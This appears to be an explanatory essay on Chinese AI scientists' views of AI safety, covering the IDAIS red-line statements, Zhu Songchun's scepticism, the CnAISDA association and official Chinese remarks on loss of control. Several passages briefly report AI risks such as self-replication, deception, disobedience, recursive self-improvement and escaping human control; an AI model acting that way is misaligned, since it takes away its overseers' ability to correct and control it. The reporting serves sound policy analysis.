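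The signatories rely on outside checks. According to Gardels, at Venice they asked developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong makes a Chinese case for such checks, asking whether trust should rest on "goodwill that remains unproven" or on mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly. Dong accepts that verification has limits and that people will still dispute where the red lines belong and where the test data came from. The same question applies to AI agents, because their good values are also unproven until somebody checks them.

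Developers can combine the two approaches. Good values would help an agent in the many situations that rule-makers did not foresee, and outside limits would contain some of the damage when those values failed. The Shanghai signatories called for both verifiable red lines and research into "safe-by-design" systems, which developers would make safe from the start instead of adding protections later. This goal is close to Zhu's own ambition. His low opinion of language models also strengthens the case for limits, because if today's systems have no real values, they need outside restraints.

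The wording of the Beijing statement conflicts more sharply with Zhu's goal. An agent that could handle an unlimited range of tasks, as Zhu's definition requires, could presumably also attack a computer network or copy itself. An agent that learned on its own would be improving itself, perhaps without anyone's explicit approval. Read literally, the Beijing red lines would forbid the machine that Zhu wants to build. The Shanghai signatories instead wrote of actions that AI must never take, and a limit on actions would still allow such a machine to be built.

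### Is the alarm American?

Zhu describes the AI boom as a trio played by Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. Technology companies need money, investors need a story that supports high prices, and the American government wants a technological lead, so the promise of AGI suits all of them. He traces the story to 2014–2016, when Google bought DeepMind, OpenAI began work and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo became famous, as American politics was turning towards "America First". Even if the bubble bursts, he argues, the United States will keep the data centres, power supply, chips and talent that the money paid for. He complains that Chinese researchers take in information from America and then invite American experts to explain it to them again.

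Much of this is plausible. Companies do raise money on the promise of AGI, and a country that takes its research questions from abroad may neglect better ones of its own. Ideas about AI safety have also spread across political systems, taking different forms in each, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

But Chinese scientists have helped make the case for extreme risk from the start of IDAIS. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene its first meeting, where the signatories warned that future systems might "escape human control altogether" (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). More than half of the Beijing signatories came from China. Xi Jinping's remarks in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) show that concern about loss of control has since reached the top of the Chinese state.

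Zhu could explain the signatures by saying that Chinese scientists may have absorbed an American story. The Fudan experiments are harder to explain this way. OpenAI and Google had published reassuring results on self-replication, and a Chinese university raised the alarm, partly on the basis of a Chinese company's model. Xudong Pan, who led the work, later signed the Shanghai statement, according to IDAIS. If fear of AI were mainly American marketing, one would expect the American companies to raise the alarm and the Chinese university to be reassuring. But the Fudan team took its picture of the threat largely from American companies and evaluators, so Zhu could still say that Americans had chosen the question. The best way to test his suspicion would be to have the experiments repeated by researchers who gain nothing from a frightening answer.

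Zhu's documented complaint is about hype, and he has denied calling AI safety and regulation unimportant, so it would be a mistake to say he dismisses them. Someone can think language models are overrated and still want a ban on machines that copy themselves without permission. Finding out whether Zhu does would require asking him which of the five red lines he would accept.

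## What the signatures and Zhu's absence show about Chinese AI scientists

Four of the thirteen Chinese signatories of the Beijing statement hold university posts, three have led BAAI, and Zeng Yi belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. Three came from companies: Zhipu AI and ByteDance, which develop large language models, and RealAI, which sells tools for securing AI systems. The other two are the investor Edward Tian and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. So by early 2024 some of the people building China's leading models, and some whom officials listen to, were willing to sign a warning about catastrophe.

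The group is more closely connected than its members' job titles suggest. Fu leads a research centre at Tsinghua University, and the chief scientists of Zhipu and RealAI, who did not sign, were both Tsinghua professors. Counting those ties, nine of the thirteen have a link to Tsinghua or BAAI, and BAAI co-hosted the meeting. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or DeepSeek signed, and neither did any serving government official. The list of signatories cannot be used to estimate how many Chinese AI scientists agree with them.

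Eight of the thirteen signed again in Venice six months later, according to the labels on the series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. All eight came from universities or research institutes. The three company signatories and the investor did not sign again, although Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, did. Executives may simply have found Beijing easier to reach than Venice.

### A Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

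Several signatories later helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its founders describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the idea to November 2023, when the British and American governments announced their institutes. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists warmed to the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some websites already purported to represent such an institute. Because CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, the government did not have to choose between the competing groups.

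Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members of the association: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two think tanks linked to the industry ministry. BIGAI is not on the list, and Zhu is not among the four people whom Singer and colleagues single out as the association's builders. Those four, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, all signed the Beijing statement. Zhu has an indirect link to the association because he heads Peking University's AI institute, but a university can join an association without involving each of its deans.

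The association's main job is to represent China abroad. Some of its members test AI models, but in mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no staff, research team or budget belonging to the association itself. Britain's institute, by comparison, had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. The association's website was only in English. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

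The document that the association shared in Paris has more substance. Both language versions call for scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, and for early warning of AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The document includes the idea behind the five Beijing prohibitions, but not the prohibitions themselves.

In July 2025 the association hosted a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where several of its members released a framework of safety commitments for Chinese companies. According to the security news site Secrss (2025), the framework added frontier risks and international cooperation to an earlier set of commitments. Seventeen companies had endorsed the earlier set in December 2024, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, none of which had a signatory to the Beijing statement. The commitments are voluntary, so they widen participation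 more than they bind companies. An official from a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, spoke at the session. This is consistent with what Singer and colleagues suggest, that the commission may be the association's patron in government. The association's leaders have been vague about this.

### Two signatories in Washington

At the end of April 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a panel on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI, which US Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired. According to MIRI, Zeng told the panel that there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical way to do it.

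Xue was more diplomatic. In the transcript in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he said international efforts are fragmented because people cannot see the risks clearly, technology moves faster than rules, and geopolitics keeps the main AI powers apart. He rejected the idea that China and the United States are in a race, and proposed that they work together on safety standards and emergency procedures.

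Sanders also asked what China was doing at home. Xue said its approach was to act quickly, accept that the rules will have gaps, and update them later. He said regulators should prefer a nudge to a heavy punishment, except when the public interest is in clear danger. This is a sensible way to regulate chatbots, but it is in tension with the statement Xue signed in Beijing, whose argument is that after some failures nobody would be able to fix the rules. The exception for clear dangers may be how he reconciles the two.

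### Why they speak

Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote the study of the association, thinks it very unlikely that Chinese scientists talk about safety to make the West complacent while China races ahead, as some foreign observers suspect. In Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he points out that most of the remarks he collected are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. If they were meant to deceive foreigners, the effort was very poorly executed, because their main effect has been to tell the Chinese public that AI is dangerous.

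This argument rules out only one motive. Elmgren himself finds it plausible that some experts comment on AI safety largely to place themselves in a global class of far-sighted technologists. He suspects this most of experts whose interest in the subject is recent and shallow. Scientists may also want standing at home, and warning about AI became a safer way to gain it after July 2024, when the Communist Party's leaders included a system for supervising AI safety in their plans for the next five years.

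Earlier remarks are therefore better evidence of sincerity, and several signatories made them. Xue chaired the advisory committee behind China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which require that AI always be under human control. In July 2023, Zeng warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. Early in July 2024, shortly before the party meeting, Yao told the Shanghai conference that people were "going to be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

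The party-state also limits what anyone can say. Elmgren thinks experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote, but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its position. Yao used that freedom in October 2025, when he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Chinese policy puts AI-driven growth first, so he seems unlikely to have been repeating a party message.

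Singer and colleagues think the leading experts are genuinely worried, while the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in the global discussion. This account seems the most convincing, partly because it explains why an association with so many worried members has so little power to test anything.

### What China's leaders now say

Xi Jinping said at the opening of the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". According to MIRI, he also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In September TC260, the body that writes China's main cybersecurity and AI standards, said AI was showing a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which systems speed up their own development. It also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. Two of the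 five Beijing red lines cover self-improvement and deception, but the Beijing signatories wanted a ban on self-improvement, while TC260 asks for "attention and vigilance" toward it.

The signatories may have contributed to this change, but it could also have other causes. Singer and colleagues thought in 2025 that the association's experts might be influencing the leadership, and several of those experts advise it. But the leaders have also watched AI systems become much more capable, and Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control matches the norms of 2021, two years before IDAIS began.

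Two days later, at the same conference, Zhu gave a speech linking talk of extinction to marketing. The limits on public speech evidently allow both Yao's alarm and Zhu's scepticism, so they alone cannot explain why Yao signs warnings and Zhu apparently does not.

The governments have moved more slowly than the scientists. Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, the first since a single round in May 2024. The talks had not taken place by 31 August, when Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads, wrote about them in *Foreign Policy*. It is unclear whether they had begun by early December.

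Xiao's article says that Washington wants to discuss shared dangers while it widens sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing had not publicly set out its own agenda. She suggests that they start by discussing cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals and terrorists, and by naming emergency contacts in each government so that neither side mistakes an AI malfunction for an attack. Experts at IDAIS and similar meetings have already discussed many of these subjects, and Xiao concludes that the main obstacles are political. If she is right, the dialogues have given officials ideas to work from, but another scientists' statement would do little to bring the two governments together.

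### What one missing name can show

Zhu may be absent from the Beijing list because he was not invited, was unavailable, was unwilling to sign, or had no interest in the exercise, though other explanations are possible.

Zhu quite possibly had a scheduling conflict. His political advisory body holds its annual session in early March, alongside the national legislature. In 2025 the two sessions ran from 4 to 11 March. If the calendar was similar in 2024, the scientists met on 10 and 11 March, at the end of one of Zhu's busiest fortnights. He may also have been unwilling to take part, which would fit his remarks about extinction and marketing, though he made those more than two years later. Or he may have been uninterested because he was absorbed in building AGI.

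Any of the four reasons would explain why Zhu is not on the list, so his absence does not show which is correct. It is also weak evidence about whether he supports the red lines. Suppose, for illustration, that a supporter of Zhu's rank had a one-in-ten chance of signing, given how few people the organisers could invite, and that an opponent had no chance. Zhu's absence would then be certain if he opposed the red lines and 90 per cent likely if he supported them. Someone who started with even odds should put the probability that he opposes them at only about 53 per cent.

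A Chinese scientist could care a good deal about AI safety and not be on the list of signatories. In his essay, Elmgren profiles three Chinese scientists who have been among the most vocal on AI safety, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, and only Huang signed in Beijing. Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which according to Logogram has done much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous abilities. Zhang, of Tsinghua, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

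Four open letters are a slightly better test, because a scientist can sign an open letter without being invited to a private meeting.

| Statement | What the signatories ask for | Chinese signatories of the Beijing statement who signed include | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi | Not established |
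| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi | Not among the leading names; otherwise not established |
| Call for AI red lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun | No |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang Peng | Not established |

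The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), has 31,810 signatures, so a name could easily be missed. The Center for AI Safety's extinction-risk statement, *Statement on AI Risk*, lists prominent signatories first, and Zhu is not among them.

The clearest evidence is from September 2025, when BAAI and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as organisations. Neither Zhu nor BIGAI appears in the call or in its longer list of *Individual Signatories*. Signatories do not have to endorse any particular red line, so disliking the Beijing wording would not have kept Zhu from signing. His absence is only weak evidence that he lacked enthusiasm for the project in general, because most AI scientists in China and elsewhere did not sign either.

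Zhu's ambition to build AGI would not by itself explain his absence, because Zhang Peng signed the superintelligence statement even though he runs Z.ai, which develops some of China's leading models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight large AI developers, and Zhang is the only leader of one of these companies who signed.

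### Huang Tiejun, who did sign

Huang Tiejun is a good comparison for Zhu because each has led an ambitious AI institute in Beijing and both are professors at Peking University. As early as 2015, Huang argued that nothing fundamental prevented engineers from building a "superbrain" that surpassed people, and that they might do so by imitating the human brain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that he might be too optimistic and that nobody yet knew whether angels or devils were coming.

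In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of AGI. They traced the dangers to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to a machine "consciousness" that people might not be able to control. Elmgren finds the paper's remedies muddled. At one point Huang's group proposes instilling human values through evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection. In the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and say that only completely emulating a human brain would work.

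Huang signed the pause letter in 2023, and in 2025 he credited it with delaying GPT-5, a claim Logogram calls implausible. In the same interview he said that the right response to danger is to build stronger shields, and that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp. This is hard to reconcile with a pause, or with red lines that forbid certain abilities outright. He has also said that spending on risks should match the passion for development, yet BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. His signature on the Beijing statement therefore doesn't clearly show what he would forbid.

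Huang and Zhu disagree mainly about where AI is heading. In 2024 Huang predicted that within 20 years machines would do anything people can do, orders of magnitude faster, and asked what would be left for people. Zhu expects people to keep an advantage over machines. He also distrusts open letters that call for a pause, one of which lists his Peking University colleague as a signatory.
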